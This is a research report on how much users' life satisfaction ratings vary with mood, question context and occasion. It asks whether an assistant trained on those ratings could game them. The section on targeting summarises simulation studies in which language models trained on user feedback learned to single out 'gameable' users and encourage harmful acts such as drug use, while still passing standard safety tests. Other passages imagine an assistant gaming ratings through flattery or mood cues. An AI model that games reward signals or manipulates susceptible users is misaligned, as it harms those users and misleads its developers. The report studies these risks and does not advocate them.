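Comparing ratings of life with ratings of its parts can also mislead. The model treats anything that raises only the life satisfaction rating as error, such as a preceding question that brings to mind a proud moment. Conversely, someone who happens to choose high numbers throughout one questionnaire would appear to have had a good day. Some of the influences the model detects are also real but temporary changes in a person's life. A worker who had a miserable month in a temporary job was less satisfied for a good reason, and an assistant that helped her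 through it would not be exploiting the rating.

### The same question twice in an hour

Asking the question twice in one interview is a more direct test, because almost nothing in a person's life changes in an hour. In 1999, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack wrote that answers given within an hour of each other usually correlated at about .40 and never above .60. Schimmack and colleagues reply that this misrepresents the evidence. A meta-analysis of large surveys found an average correlation of about .60 over short intervals, and correlations for questionnaires with several items exceed .80 over a month.

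Even with a correlation of .60, ratings change a lot in one hour. One possible reason is that people base their second answer on whatever the interview has just brought to mind, in which case an interviewer or an assistant could steer it. Another is that they have a fairly settled view of their lives but find it hard to express as a number, so they give a slightly different one each time.

In *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* (2018), Lucas, Freedman and Cornman tried to separate real change from noise. Their study is the source of the correlation of .62 between answers at the start and end of a one-hour interview, which means that 38% of the variance did not repeat. The same people had also answered the question in several earlier years.

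Lucas reports that people's first and second answers matched their answers from earlier years equally well, with correlations between .40 and .50 in both cases. If the interview had pushed people away from their usual view of their lives, the second answers should have matched less well.

But this comparison could miss a fairly large effect. Suppose the first answer correlates at .45 with an earlier year's answer, and the interview then adds irrelevant influences to the second answer equal to 20% of the original variance. The standard deviation of the second answers grows by a factor of the square root of 1.2, so their correlation with the earlier year's answer falls only to .41. Researchers need a large sample to tell .41 from .45 with any confidence. The correlations would also be equal if something irrelevant, such as the topics raised before the first answer, had influenced both answers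 to the same extent.

The stronger evidence comes from Lucas, Freedman and Cornman, who tested whether information made salient by the interview between the two answers changed the final ratings. They found only small effects, and the position of the question in the interview also had little influence. People did change their answers, but the content of the interview did little to explain the direction of the change. This evidence is about ordinary survey questions, though, which nobody had chosen to raise the rating.

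An older Australian study found much more consistent answers. *Study Headey & Krause (1994)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness's collection of survey findings, records that 502 adults in the state of Victoria answered the same single question at the beginning and end of an interview. Their answers correlated at .80, so only 20% of the variance failed to repeat. They chose from nine labelled answers between "terrible" and "delighted", and it may be easier to repeat a label such as "pleased" than a number. The samples differed too, so we can't say how much the labels contributed.

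Memory probably makes all such correlations too high. Someone who remembers saying 7 may repeat it to appear consistent, even if they would otherwise have said 8. A single, fresh answer could therefore contain more random error than these studies imply.

### Influences of different lengths

The same influence can count as systematic in one of these studies and as error in another. The table below shows how four examples would be classified.

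| What affects the rating | Same question after six weeks | Other ratings on the same day | Same question within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two difficult months | Systematic | Systematic, if other ratings fall too | Affects both answers, so it repeats |
| A good mood that lasts all day | Error | Systematic, if other ratings rise too | Affects both answers, so it repeats |
| A question late in the interview that changes only the final life satisfaction rating | Error | Error | Part of the 38% that does not repeat |
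| Wavering between a 7 and an 8 | Error | Error | Part of the 38% that does not repeat |

A good mood that lasts all day is the most relevant example for an assistant, because a conversation at lunchtime could produce one before a follow-up question in the evening. Only the comparison with other ratings can detect such a mood, and even that comparison can't separate it from influences that last for weeks. Diary studies that ask the same people every day are better at isolating it.

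The influences in the last two rows are both part of the 38%, and researchers cannot tell them apart using the correlation between two answers. Researchers can only look for particular causes, as Lucas, Freedman and Cornman did with the content of their interview. They may have missed a cause that they had no data on.

### How much an assistant could influence

Exploitable variance is the share of the variation in ratings that an assistant could in principle influence through the moment of answering. The studies above suggest that it is about 10% to 38% for a single question.

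The lower figure, about a tenth of the variance, represents influences that researchers have detected. The six-week retest and the comparison with other ratings both give roughly this figure, although they detect partly different things. The share an assistant could affect by making the moment of answering more pleasant could be smaller, because some of that tenth reflects real but brief changes in people's lives and some may reflect remembered answers.

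The upper figure includes everything in a rating that doesn't repeat within an hour, on the assumption that all of it is open to influence. There is some reason to assume this. A man who can't decide between a 7 and an 8 picks one more or less at random, but a friendly remark might tip him towards the 8. His indecision produces random error as long as nothing pushes him consistently in one direction, and the error could stop being random if an assistant learned to push him that way.

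The 38% excludes day-long moods, because they affect both answers given within the hour. The remainder in the yearly panels includes such moods and is similar in size, at 28–42% of the variance. About 40% is therefore a reasonable upper limit for influences that already vary from one occasion to another.

Most of the 38% is probably noise. If strong passing influences were common, they should often affect several ratings at once, but the error terms for life satisfaction and its parts correlated at only .18. An influence on the life satisfaction rating alone might not show up in that correlation, but the most obvious candidate, the content of the interview, had only small effects. Even if all of the 12.5% from the German study belonged within the 38%, about two-thirds of the 38% would have no known cause. That assumption overstates the systematic part, because influences that last for weeks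 would still be present an hour later.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the total variance is 4. An occasion component of 10% therefore has a variance of 0.4 and typically moves a person's rating about 0.6 points up or down. A component of 38% would typically move it about 1.2 points. Occasions and chance already produce these differences when nobody is trying to influence the answer.

### Practice makes the answers more consistent

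The amount of noise also depends on how often people have answered before. In the six-week data from Schimmack and colleagues, life satisfaction ratings correlated at .71 among long-standing panel members but at only .55 among newcomers, although both groups had the same six weeks in which their lives could change. The difference was larger for life satisfaction than for satisfaction with any single part of life. For leisure, for example, the correlations were .59 and .53, too close to count as a real difference.

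Schimmack and colleagues conclude that practice raises reliability by 10–15 percentage points. Long-standing panel members may have learned to answer more precisely, as Ehrhardt and colleagues suggested, or they may say 7 out of habit, which would make their answers more consistent but not more accurate. Those who stay for many years may also have been more careful respondents to begin with.

The practice effect is smaller in other countries. Lucas and Donnellan used the simpler model to compare the earlier and later halves of their four panels. Reliability rose from .58 to .65 in Germany, but only from .62 to .64 in Australia and from .62 to .66 in Switzerland, and it stayed at .63 in Britain. The effect may therefore depend on something about the German survey. Or most of the learning may happen in the first few interviews, and an average over half a panel would hide it.

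A developer who asked users for a rating every month would get answers from both new and practised respondents. New users' answers would contain the most noise. Among the German newcomers, 45% of the variance did not repeat after six weeks, compared with 29% among the panel members. With practice, users' ratings would become a cleaner training signal, whether or not the assistant had learned to influence them. None of these studies tested whether practised respondents are also harder to influence. People with a habitual answer might be, but the higher correlations alone can't show it, because less random variation would also produce them.

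### Single questions and longer scales

The usual way to reduce noise is to ask more questions. Hinz and colleagues recommend the full SWLS over a single question for this reason, and cite studies in which the two correlated at .73 and .67. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, random error would limit their correlation to about .77, given reliabilities of .72 for the single question and .82 for the SWLS. The two therefore seem to measure nearly the same thing, the SWLS with less error.

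A longer scale could increase the occasion component's share of the variance, because averaging several answers does not remove a mood that raises them all equally. Suppose 63% of the variance in a single answer comes from lasting differences, 10% from the occasion component and 27% from random error. Averaging five such answers cuts the random error from 27 to about 5 units of variance, and the total from 100 to about 78. The occasion component stays at 10 units, so its share rises to almost 13%. A developer who switched to a longer scale would get a more reliable rating that depended slightly more on the occasion.

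*The Measurement of Variability and Change in Life Satisfaction*, a Dutch study, found the opposite. It compared three single questions with an established longer scale, using 4,034 people who answered all of them in four yearly surveys within six years. Compared with the longer scale, the single questions had a larger share of variance specific to the occasion and a smaller share from lasting differences between people.

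At least one part of the calculation above must therefore be wrong, most likely the assumption that passing influences affect every item equally. If some of them affect only one item, they partly cancel out in a longer scale, as random error does. The German results support this explanation, since most of what lasted six weeks was specific to the life satisfaction question. The content of the items may also matter. An unexpected compliment could easily change how satisfied someone is with life "these days", but is less likely to change whether they think they have got the important things they wanted.

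Longer scales still have an occasion component. Schimmack and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Michael Eid and Ed Diener in which influences that affected all the items on one occasion accounted for about 10% of the variance in life satisfaction.

In the Dutch comparison, the single questions tracked the average decline in life satisfaction over the life course about as well as the longer scale, but they were less sensitive to the loss of paid work. When used to train an assistant, a single question is more affected by the occasion than the longer scale and may miss some of the changes in users' lives that the developer wants to reward, though users are more likely to answer one question than five.

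Occasion-specific effects were also larger among younger respondents than older respondents. The estimate of about 10% comes from panels that represent adults of all ages, so it may be too low for an assistant whose users are mostly young.

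## How much do one person's ratings move from day to day, and whose move most?

Yearly panels can't show how much a person's rating moves from day to day, so researchers use studies that ask more often. In a daily diary study, participants answer the same questions every evening for a week or two. In an experience-sampling study, a phone or handheld computer prompts them several times a day, and they answer on the spot.

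Both designs split the variance in ratings into a part between people and a part within each person. Suppose two women rate their lives on three evenings. One answers 5, 6 and 7, and the other answers 2, 3 and 4. Their averages, 6 and 3, are each 1.5 points from the overall mean of 4.5, so the variance between people is 1.5² = 2.25. Each woman's answers differ from her own average by −1, 0 and +1, so the variance within a person is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The total variance is 2.92, and 23% of it is within people.

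The within-person share covers everything that changes during the study, including random error, but not anything that lasts longer than the study. A woman in the middle of two hard months will give low ratings throughout a two-week diary, so she will look like a generally less satisfied person.

### What the diaries found

Most diary studies ask how satisfied people were with that day. Willroth, John and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Short-Term Variability in Life Satisfaction*, knew of only two earlier studies that had repeatedly asked about life as a whole at short intervals. Heller, Watson and Ilies (2004) found that 18% of the variance in ratings came from changes between days. Jayawickreme, Kashdan and Tsukayama (2017), in *Examining the Effect of Affect on Life Satisfaction Judgments*, found that 9% came from changes between weeks. The weekly figure may be lower because people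 who answer once a week average over their good and bad days, but the studies also used different samples.

Willroth and colleagues followed 536 women in three samples. Most of the women rated three SWLS statements each time, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Occasions | Within-person standard deviation | Share of variance within people | Retest correlation of variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
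| 130 US adults | Every evening for 8 days, repeated two months later | .58 | 12.5% | .43 |
| 184 US undergraduates | Every evening for 14 days | .68 | 18.4% | .63 |
| 222 Canadian undergraduates | Five times a day for 14 days | .78 | 34.8% | .74 |

The within-person standard deviation is the typical distance between a person's rating on one occasion and their own average. On a typical evening, the US adults' ratings were a little over half a point from their own averages.

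The variance shares also depend on how much the women differed from one another. The US adults had all gone through a divorce or lost a job in the previous six months. Their average ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37, compared with 1.08 among the Canadian students. If the US adults had differed as little as the Canadians, the same daily movement would have made up about 19% of the variance instead of 12.5%.

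Random error could explain much of the movement in the evening diaries. If error makes up 30% of the variance in a single answer, averaging three answers cuts it from 30 units to 10 and the total from 100 to 80, so error is 12.5% of the variance in the average. That is as large as the whole within-person share among the US adults. Their answers may have contained less error than this, since they could remember what they answered the previous evening, but the within-person share alone can't show that their satisfaction really changed.

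The Canadian data are better evidence, because averaging a day's answers removes most of the noise but keeps the effect of a mood that lasted all day. When Willroth and colleagues did this, the within-person share of the variance fell from 34.8% to 24.3%. If the total variance was originally 100 units, the within-person part fell from about 35 units to 21. The women answered about four times a day, so if that part had been pure noise, it would have fallen to between 8 and 9 units. The figures fit if influences that lasted all day contributed about 16 of the original 35 units, and shorter influences and random error contributed the rest. This is a rough calculation, and the women's memory of their earlier answers may have inflated the 16-unit estimate.

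Sixteen per cent is more than the roughly 10 per cent that the panel studies attributed to the occasion. This may be partly because the Canadian women were 21 on average, and occasion-specific effects are larger among younger people. The researchers also told about half of the women to base their life satisfaction rating on their feelings over the previous 20 minutes, so some of them were probably rating that period rather than their lives.

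### How closely ratings follow mood

Emotions vary more than life satisfaction does. Across the three samples, the average within-person standard deviation was 1.14 for both positive and negative emotions and .72 for life satisfaction. Eid and Diener similarly reported in 2004 that people's life satisfaction fluctuated much less than their moods, and that the link between the two was weak.

A weak average link between mood and ratings could mean that mood slightly affects everyone's rating, or that it strongly affects some people's and doesn't affect others' at all. Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, describe three ways people might arrive at an answer. They could review their work, health and relationships one by one and combine the results. They could rely on whatever is on their mind, including how they feel. Or they could remember a conclusion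 they had already reached, just as an experienced coffee drinker knows without deliberating whether they like coffee.

Willroth and colleagues propose that people judge their lives partly from memory and partly from what is on their mind at the moment, in proportions that differ from person to person. Two women might enjoy an outing with friends equally, but only one becomes more satisfied with her life because of it. Her satisfaction then drops again during a slow drive home. Willroth and colleagues call this tendency for life satisfaction to shift with current emotions "emotion globalizing".

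To measure it, the researchers took the 108 Canadian students who had reported their emotions and estimated how much each woman's life satisfaction rose when her emotions were more positive than usual for her. On average, one extra point of positive emotion went with .57 extra points of life satisfaction. This figure varied between women with a standard deviation of .25, so it would be .82 for a woman one standard deviation above the average and .32 for a woman one below. Negative emotions had a similar effect in the opposite direction. The differences between women were fairly stable from the first half of the study to the second, with estimated retest correlations of .58 for positive emotions and .63 for negative ones.

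These 108 women answered the question about the last 20 minutes, so the .57 is probably too high for an ordinary life satisfaction question. Among them, women whose positive emotions varied more also varied more in life satisfaction, with a correlation of .78. In the two US samples, where the question didn't mention the last 20 minutes, the correlations were only .23 and .29. Willroth and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including fatigue from answering five times a day.

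In the US samples too, women whose ratings followed their emotions more closely had more variable ratings, even after the researchers accounted for how variable their emotions were. Part of this link is unavoidable, because a rating that never changes can't follow emotions. None of these results proves that emotions caused the ratings to change. Good news from a doctor, for example, could improve a woman's mood and also give her a sound reason to be more satisfied with her life. Only experiments that change people's mood can separate the effect of mood from the effect of such news.

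A later experience-sampling study, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (Anić and Tončić, 2024), suggests that the link between satisfaction and mood is brief. It used answers from 88 students in Rijeka, Croatia, whose handheld computers prompted them five times a day for a week. Satisfaction correlated at .51 with positive emotions and −.37 with negative emotions at the same moment. But emotions at one prompt hardly predicted satisfaction at the next, about three and a half hours later (correlations of .06 and −.08).

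But the students rated how satisfied they were with themselves at that moment, not with their lives. Their answers moved much more than life satisfaction ratings do. On a 0-to-100 scale, the typical within-person standard deviation was 16.8 points and the standard deviation between people was 12.8, so well over half of the variance was within people. The link with mood would probably be weaker for an ordinary life satisfaction question, and the study can't show whether it would fade as fast.

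The students also differed in how closely their satisfaction followed their emotions. The correlation between satisfaction and negative emotions had a standard deviation of .31 across students, about twice what chance would produce with roughly 29 answers per student. Willroth and colleagues studied only women, but more than 40% of the students who signed up in Rijeka were men, so these differences are probably not limited to women.

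### Whose ratings move most

About 1.5% of the women in the three samples gave exactly the same ratings every time, while the most changeable woman's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.84 points. The average within-person standard deviation was .72, and it varied between women with a standard deviation of .33. A woman one standard deviation above the average would therefore have a within-person standard deviation of 1.05, compared with .39 for a woman one below, and her ratings would have about seven times as much variance.

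Women whose ratings varied more in one period also tended to vary more in another, as the correlations in the last column of the table show. Only the correlation for the US adults, .43, compares periods separated by a gap, which was two months. It is probably an underestimate, because eight evenings are too few to measure anyone's variability precisely. The figures for the students compare consecutive halves of one study, with a correction for the smaller number of answers in each half.

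Women with more variable ratings also tended to be higher in neuroticism, the tendency to experience strong and frequent negative emotions. Someone who averages 6.8 on a 7-point scale has little room to move, so satisfied people look steady whether or not they are. To correct for this, Willroth and colleagues repeatedly drew groups with equal numbers of women above and below the midpoint of the scale. In these balanced groups, the correlation between variability and neuroticism was .26 or .27 in all three samples.

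Women whose ratings varied more had worse psychological health, with correlations between −.22 and −.37. In the US samples, the health measure combined symptoms of depression with a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, while in Canada it was self-esteem. Among the US undergraduates, variability did not help to predict psychological health once the analysis included average life satisfaction and average emotions.

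A user whose ratings move a lot is therefore somewhat more likely than others to be anxious or depressed, but the overlap is small, since neuroticism explains about 7% of the differences in variability (a correlation of .26). It is also unknown whether poor psychological health makes ratings more variable or the reverse, though Willroth and colleagues think both happen. People in poor psychological health may lack a clear view of their lives and rely on how they feel, and constantly changing satisfaction may make it harder for people to tell when something in their lives needs to change.

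It is unclear whether the same is true of men. The US undergraduate sample originally included 71 men, and variability was not linked with poor health among them, but Willroth and colleagues consider this group too small for a firm conclusion.

Some people may only seem changeable because of how they use rating scales. Someone who tends to pick extreme numbers will give variable ratings on almost any subject, and earlier research found that people whose ratings of themselves varied more also gave more variable ratings of neutral objects. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* argues that such results could have another explanation. Willroth and colleagues also have some evidence that scale habits aren't the whole explanation. The US adults also rated how much each day's events would affect their lives, and the variability of these ratings correlated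 at only .09 with the variability of their life satisfaction ratings.

### What an average hides

An assistant that adapts to each user can gain from behaviour that raises only a few users' ratings, even if that behaviour would lower the average when used on everyone. Suppose that gushing about whatever is going well raises the ratings of one user in ten by a full point, but irritates the other nine, whose ratings fall by 0.2. Used on everyone, it would change the average rating by 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, and training would discourage it. If the assistant could recognise the one user in ten and gush only to them, the average would rise by 0.1. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a d of 0.05, which few studies could detect, although d would be 0.5 for the targeted users.

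A developer can add to this problem by calculating the reward with a model trained to predict the raw rating from a conversation. Most of the variance in ratings is between people, so such a model would mostly learn to recognise contented users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how one team trained chat models for a live product, reports a similar shortcut with a simpler signal, users' positive reactions. The share of positive reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so models could predict them well by recognising the use, without judging the quality of the reply. The team decided not to optimise such signals directly, and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

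A developer could avoid this shortcut by rewarding the change from each user's own average, but most of the large rewards would then come from users whose ratings vary a lot. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the changeable woman described above would be at least one point above her average on about one day in six, and the steady woman on about one day in 200. Dividing each change by the user's standard deviation would even out users' influence, but the developer would need many ratings from each user to estimate that standard deviation.

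### Models that learned to pick out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that an assistant can learn this kind of targeting without anyone intending it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users played by another language model. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users made their own decisions.

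The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users even when they made up only 2% of all users, and it still gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to encourage this behaviour when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

The training method helps explain how so few users could have this effect. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations but trained the model only on the ten with the best feedback and the ten with the worst. At 2%, about three of the 160 would involve gameable users. If encouraging those users earned the best feedback, their conversations could be three of the ten positive examples.

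The damage was also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than before. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the models' scores on the tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues contrast this with training on paid raters' judgments, where the model usually knows nothing about the rater and so can only learn tricks that work on most people. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* learned one such trick, which was to say "bye" more often. The share of its replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% after the more aggressive of two training runs for "love" reactions. A life satisfaction rating, however, would come from a user the assistant may have known for months.

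The users were simulated, and they gave feedback on a single conversation, not on their lives as a whole. The gameable users also wanted approval for something harmful, which is different from rating one's life according to one's mood. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour. The results on emotion globalizing make it plausible that a similar minority has life satisfaction ratings that are easy to influence, but no study has tested whether an assistant can more easily influence people whose ratings vary more.

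*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the simulations to 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated those users than the others. In conversations with a therapist-like chatbot, this gap tended to be smaller for larger models (rank correlation −.84). They often earned high ratings with safe replies.

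In two other settings, larger models showed a larger gap. The correlation between model size and the gap was .81 when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and .72 when they asked about politics. In these settings, the chatbot had no therapeutic role and no description of the user's character, so it had to recognise gameable users from how they wrote, such as by signs that they wanted validation. An assistant trained on life satisfaction ratings would be in a similar position, because it wouldn't be told how movable each user's ratings are. All 11 models are small compared with those behind current assistants, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

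The training method in this study also gave some protection. It compared five of the model's own replies to the same message, so a model could only learn a harmful reply if it had already produced one, which models with good safety training rarely did. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that methods that train a model on replies from elsewhere may lack this protection.

Assistants increasingly have the information they would need to target susceptible users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a model familiar with someone's emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them, whereas an advertisement has to appeal to many people at once. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that access to a user profile made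 them more likely to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Neither paper shows that a deployed assistant singles out susceptible users.

Real users respond to personalisation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. People whose model had access to their earlier conversations or survey answers differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. If people tell a personalised assistant more about themselves, it has more information to use in adapting to them.

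A developer could look for targeting by comparing how the assistant treats different groups of users. Anderson and colleagues want a wellbeing mode to limit disparities in which users it affirms and which it challenges. For life satisfaction ratings, the most useful comparison would be between users whose ratings change a lot and users whose ratings are steady. Willroth and colleagues judge that two weeks of daily answers are enough to measure someone's variability reliably. A developer who asked once a month would need more than a year to collect that many answers, while the assistant could pick up cues from a user's writing in the first conversation.

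## How far have experiments moved ratings by changing the moment of answering?

Experiments can show whether a change in mood causes a change in ratings, which diary studies can't. Researchers randomly choose whom to put in a good mood or who hears a particular question first. The two groups' lives are then equally good on average, so a difference between their ratings comes from the moment of answering or from chance. In small experiments from the 1980s, these differences were often larger than a standard deviation. Studies with many more people have mostly found much smaller differences.

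### An answer built on the spot

The early experiments are tied to a theory called the judgment model. Schwarz and Strack argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999) that people have no finished answer in memory when asked how satisfied they are with their lives, so they form one on the spot. They don't review every part of their lives, but stop searching once enough has come to mind to feel reasonably sure. The answer therefore depends on what comes to mind first.

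Some things come to mind on almost any occasion because a person thinks about them often. Someone going through a divorce will consider their marriage whether or not the interviewer has mentioned it. Schwarz and Strack call such information chronically accessible, and it gives ratings some stability. Other things come to mind only because something, such as the previous question, has just brought them up. This temporarily accessible information causes most context effects.

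The same memory can raise or lower a rating, depending on how the person uses it. In a 1985 experiment by Strack and two colleagues, people described three events from their lives and then rated their happiness and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 11. The average rating was 8.9 after good recent events and 7.1 after bad ones. When the events were at least five years old, the average was 7.5 after good events and 8.5 after bad ones. People seem to have counted the recent events as part of their present lives and compared their present lives with the old ones. If this result holds, an assistant could raise a rating by reminding a user how bad things used to be.

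People can answer even faster by relying on their mood. Someone who feels good can take that as a sign that their life is going well, without recalling specific events. When researchers asked several groups of Canadian adults how they had chosen their ratings, 41–53% of the reasons given referred to how they felt at that moment. But people are often wrong about the reasons for their judgments, so this is weak evidence.

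### A soundproof room and a phone call

The most famous test is *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), in which Schwarz and the psychologist Gerald Clore reported two experiments. They tested whether people use mood itself as information about their lives, or whether mood affects ratings through memory, since people in a bad mood may remember more bad things. To separate the two, they offered some participants an irrelevant explanation for how they felt. A person who blames a bad mood on the room should stop treating it as a sign of a bad life, but any bad memories would still be just as bad.

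Schwarz and Clore ran the first experiment in a small soundproof room, as they recall in *Mood as Information* (2003). They told 61 psychology students that the study was about memory for sounds. While the students waited for the memory test, the researchers asked them to help with another project by describing, in as much detail as possible, a recent event that had made them feel really good or really bad. The students then answered questions presented as preliminary, including one about life satisfaction.

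Beforehand, some students heard that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room, some heard that they had felt elated, and the rest heard nothing. Schwarz's German book *Stimmung als Information* ("Mood as Information", 1987) gives the averages. On a scale from 1 to 11, satisfaction averaged 9.3 after a happy memory and 6.2 after a sad one. Among students with a sad memory, it averaged 5.7 if they had heard nothing about the room but 8.6 if they believed it made people depressed. The two groups' moods were equally low.

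The second experiment used the weather. Interviewers phoned numbers from the University of Illinois student directory, either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or several days into a new period of rain. They pretended to be calling from Chicago. They began some calls by asking, as if making small talk, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" They told other people that the study was about weather and mood, and didn't mention the weather to the rest. Of the 93 people they reached, 84 took part, 14 in each of the six groups. The table shows average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

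| | Weather not mentioned | Weather mentioned in passing | Weather named as the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny days | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Rainy days | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

Rain lowered life satisfaction ratings by 1.7 points, but only among people who had not just been asked about the weather. Those who had been asked were in no better mood on rainy days than the others, so they apparently no longer took their mood as evidence about their lives.

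In both experiments, the explanations affected only people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore first thought this was because people look for a reason for bad moods but not for good ones. In 2003 they wrote that this interpretation had been "off the mark".

The results also suggest that ratings have more room to fall than to rise. The first experiment included a comparison group who answered before describing any event. On a 7-point scale, these students rated their current happiness at 5.1, compared with 5.5 after a happy memory and 3.7 after a sad one. The 0.4-point difference between the comparison and happy groups could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the happy and sad groups was therefore a drop, which would not help an assistant trained to raise ratings.

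Such an assistant might raise ratings more among users who already feel low. In the phone experiment, one casual remark about the weather raised ratings by almost two points. An assistant that said "it's been a grey week" just before the follow-up question would be doing the same thing. It would be gaming the rating, but if the theory is right, it would also make the answer more accurate.

### Too large to be true?

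A gap of 1.7 points is very large for this question. In *Rain & Happiness*, a post on a research methods blog, Simonsohn (2015) compares it with the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people whose husband or wife died. He calculated a standard deviation of about 1.69 from the published statistics, so the effect size (d) was about 1.0.

The sunny-day interviews also all took place on just two dates, so anything else that happened on campus around then could have affected the ratings. The interviewers didn't know the hypothesis about mentioning the weather, but they assumed that people are happier when the sun shines, which may have influenced how they conducted the calls. Neither problem easily explains why mentioning the weather closed the gap, because the interviewers made equal numbers of calls of each kind every day.

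Lucas raises a more general objection, which comes from a paper by Yap and colleagues. A sad memory can affect a rating through mood only in two steps. It has to change the person's mood, and the mood has to change the rating. If everything is measured in standard deviations, the total effect is the two steps multiplied together:

effect on rating = effect on mood × strength of the link between mood and rating

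The link between mood and life satisfaction ratings behaves like a correlation and can't exceed 1, so a mood induction can't affect the rating more than it affects mood. Yet in earlier studies, mood inductions typically moved life satisfaction by a d of 1 to 2.5, which is as much as or more than they usually move mood itself.

In the 1983 laboratory experiment, the memories moved current happiness by a d of about 1.3, life satisfaction by about 1.6 and happiness with life as a whole by about 2.1. These estimates come from the experiment's test statistics and assume the groups were about equal in size. Random error in the mood question could have made the first figure too small, but the link between mood and the life ratings would still have to be close to perfect to produce the other two.

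Describing a sad event also brings sad facts to mind, and these could lower the rating even if mood had no effect. Schwarz and Clore chose this task partly because it favoured the memory explanation. But they concluded that the facts had little influence, since students who described sad events but blamed the room for how they felt were nearly as satisfied as those who described happy ones. If they are right, mood accounts for almost the whole effect.

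*Sad mood and poor sleep are related to task-unrelated thoughts* reports a more recent experiment in which a happy induction raised mood by 0.91 standard deviations compared with a neutral one, and a sad induction lowered it by 1.42. If the link between mood and life satisfaction ratings is .2, the happy induction would raise ratings by 0.18 standard deviations and the sad one would lower them by 0.28. Even with a perfect link, the happy induction would raise ratings by only 0.91.

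Small samples can produce inflated effects without any misconduct. Lucas reports that Yap and colleagues collected as many mood studies as they could find and counted an average of 11 participants per group. With two groups of 11, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.89 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.15, about one such study in twenty would find a significant difference in the expected direction, and it would overestimate the effect by a factor of about six or more. Journals rarely published studies without significant results, so these overestimates could accumulate in the literature. Lucas adds that researchers with very similar designs ran different analyses and emphasised different results, which made chance findings more likely to be mistaken for real effects.

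### Nine larger replications

Yap, Anusic and Wortman (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, repeated the mood experiments in nine studies of 118 to 401 participants, 2,046 in total. Some studies followed an earlier procedure closely, and others tested the same idea in a new way. Most found no statistically significant effect on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. Lucas puts the combined effect size at a d of around .15, less than a tenth of the average in the earlier work. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.3 of a point on the 0–10 scale.

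An 80% chance of detecting a d of .15 requires about 700 people in each group, and none of the nine studies had that many in total. Most of them would have come out non-significant even if .15 were exactly right, so the non-significant results don't show that mood has no effect. If each study had compared two equal groups, the combined estimate of .15 would have a margin of error of about .09 in either direction, giving a range from .06 to .24. The real margin is probably somewhat wider. The replications are therefore consistent with a small effect of mood and rule out one anywhere near the original size.

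Other kinds of self-report also seem hard to shift. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put people in good and bad moods, but the participants' answers about working conditions, health and personality changed little or not at all. Job satisfaction was one of a few possible exceptions, though the study tested so many items that this effect could be due to chance. The judgment model predicts weak effects on specific questions, because people asked about their job can think about the job itself, so these results count against the model less than they seem to.

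Schwarz, Strack and colleagues had reported this pattern in 1987. They tested people around football matches that the German team won or did not win, and in pleasant and unpleasant rooms. General life satisfaction followed mood strongly, but satisfaction with particular parts of life did not. Satisfaction with housing even seems to have moved the opposite way. According to *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, people in the pleasant room were less satisfied with their own housing than people in the unpleasant room, presumably because it looked shabby by comparison.

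Schimmack argues on Replication Index that the early experiments show only that people may use their mood to rate their life satisfaction when a researcher has deliberately created that mood, not that they do so in an ordinary survey. This is a good reason to trust surveys, but an assistant could also create a mood, as the researchers did.

### Weather in a million interviews

Researchers can easily check the weather result with existing surveys by looking up whether it was raining when each person answered. Lucas and Lawless did this in 2013 for almost a million people in the United States and found no evidence that the weather systematically influenced life satisfaction. The effects were no larger on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or on days that differed from the ones just before.

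Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, report "robust evidence" that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction in Australia. Simonsohn uses the same study as an example of a failure to replicate because the effect was "basically zero". They can both be right, because a sample of about 90,000 observations can detect an effect far too small to matter to anyone trying to raise a rating.

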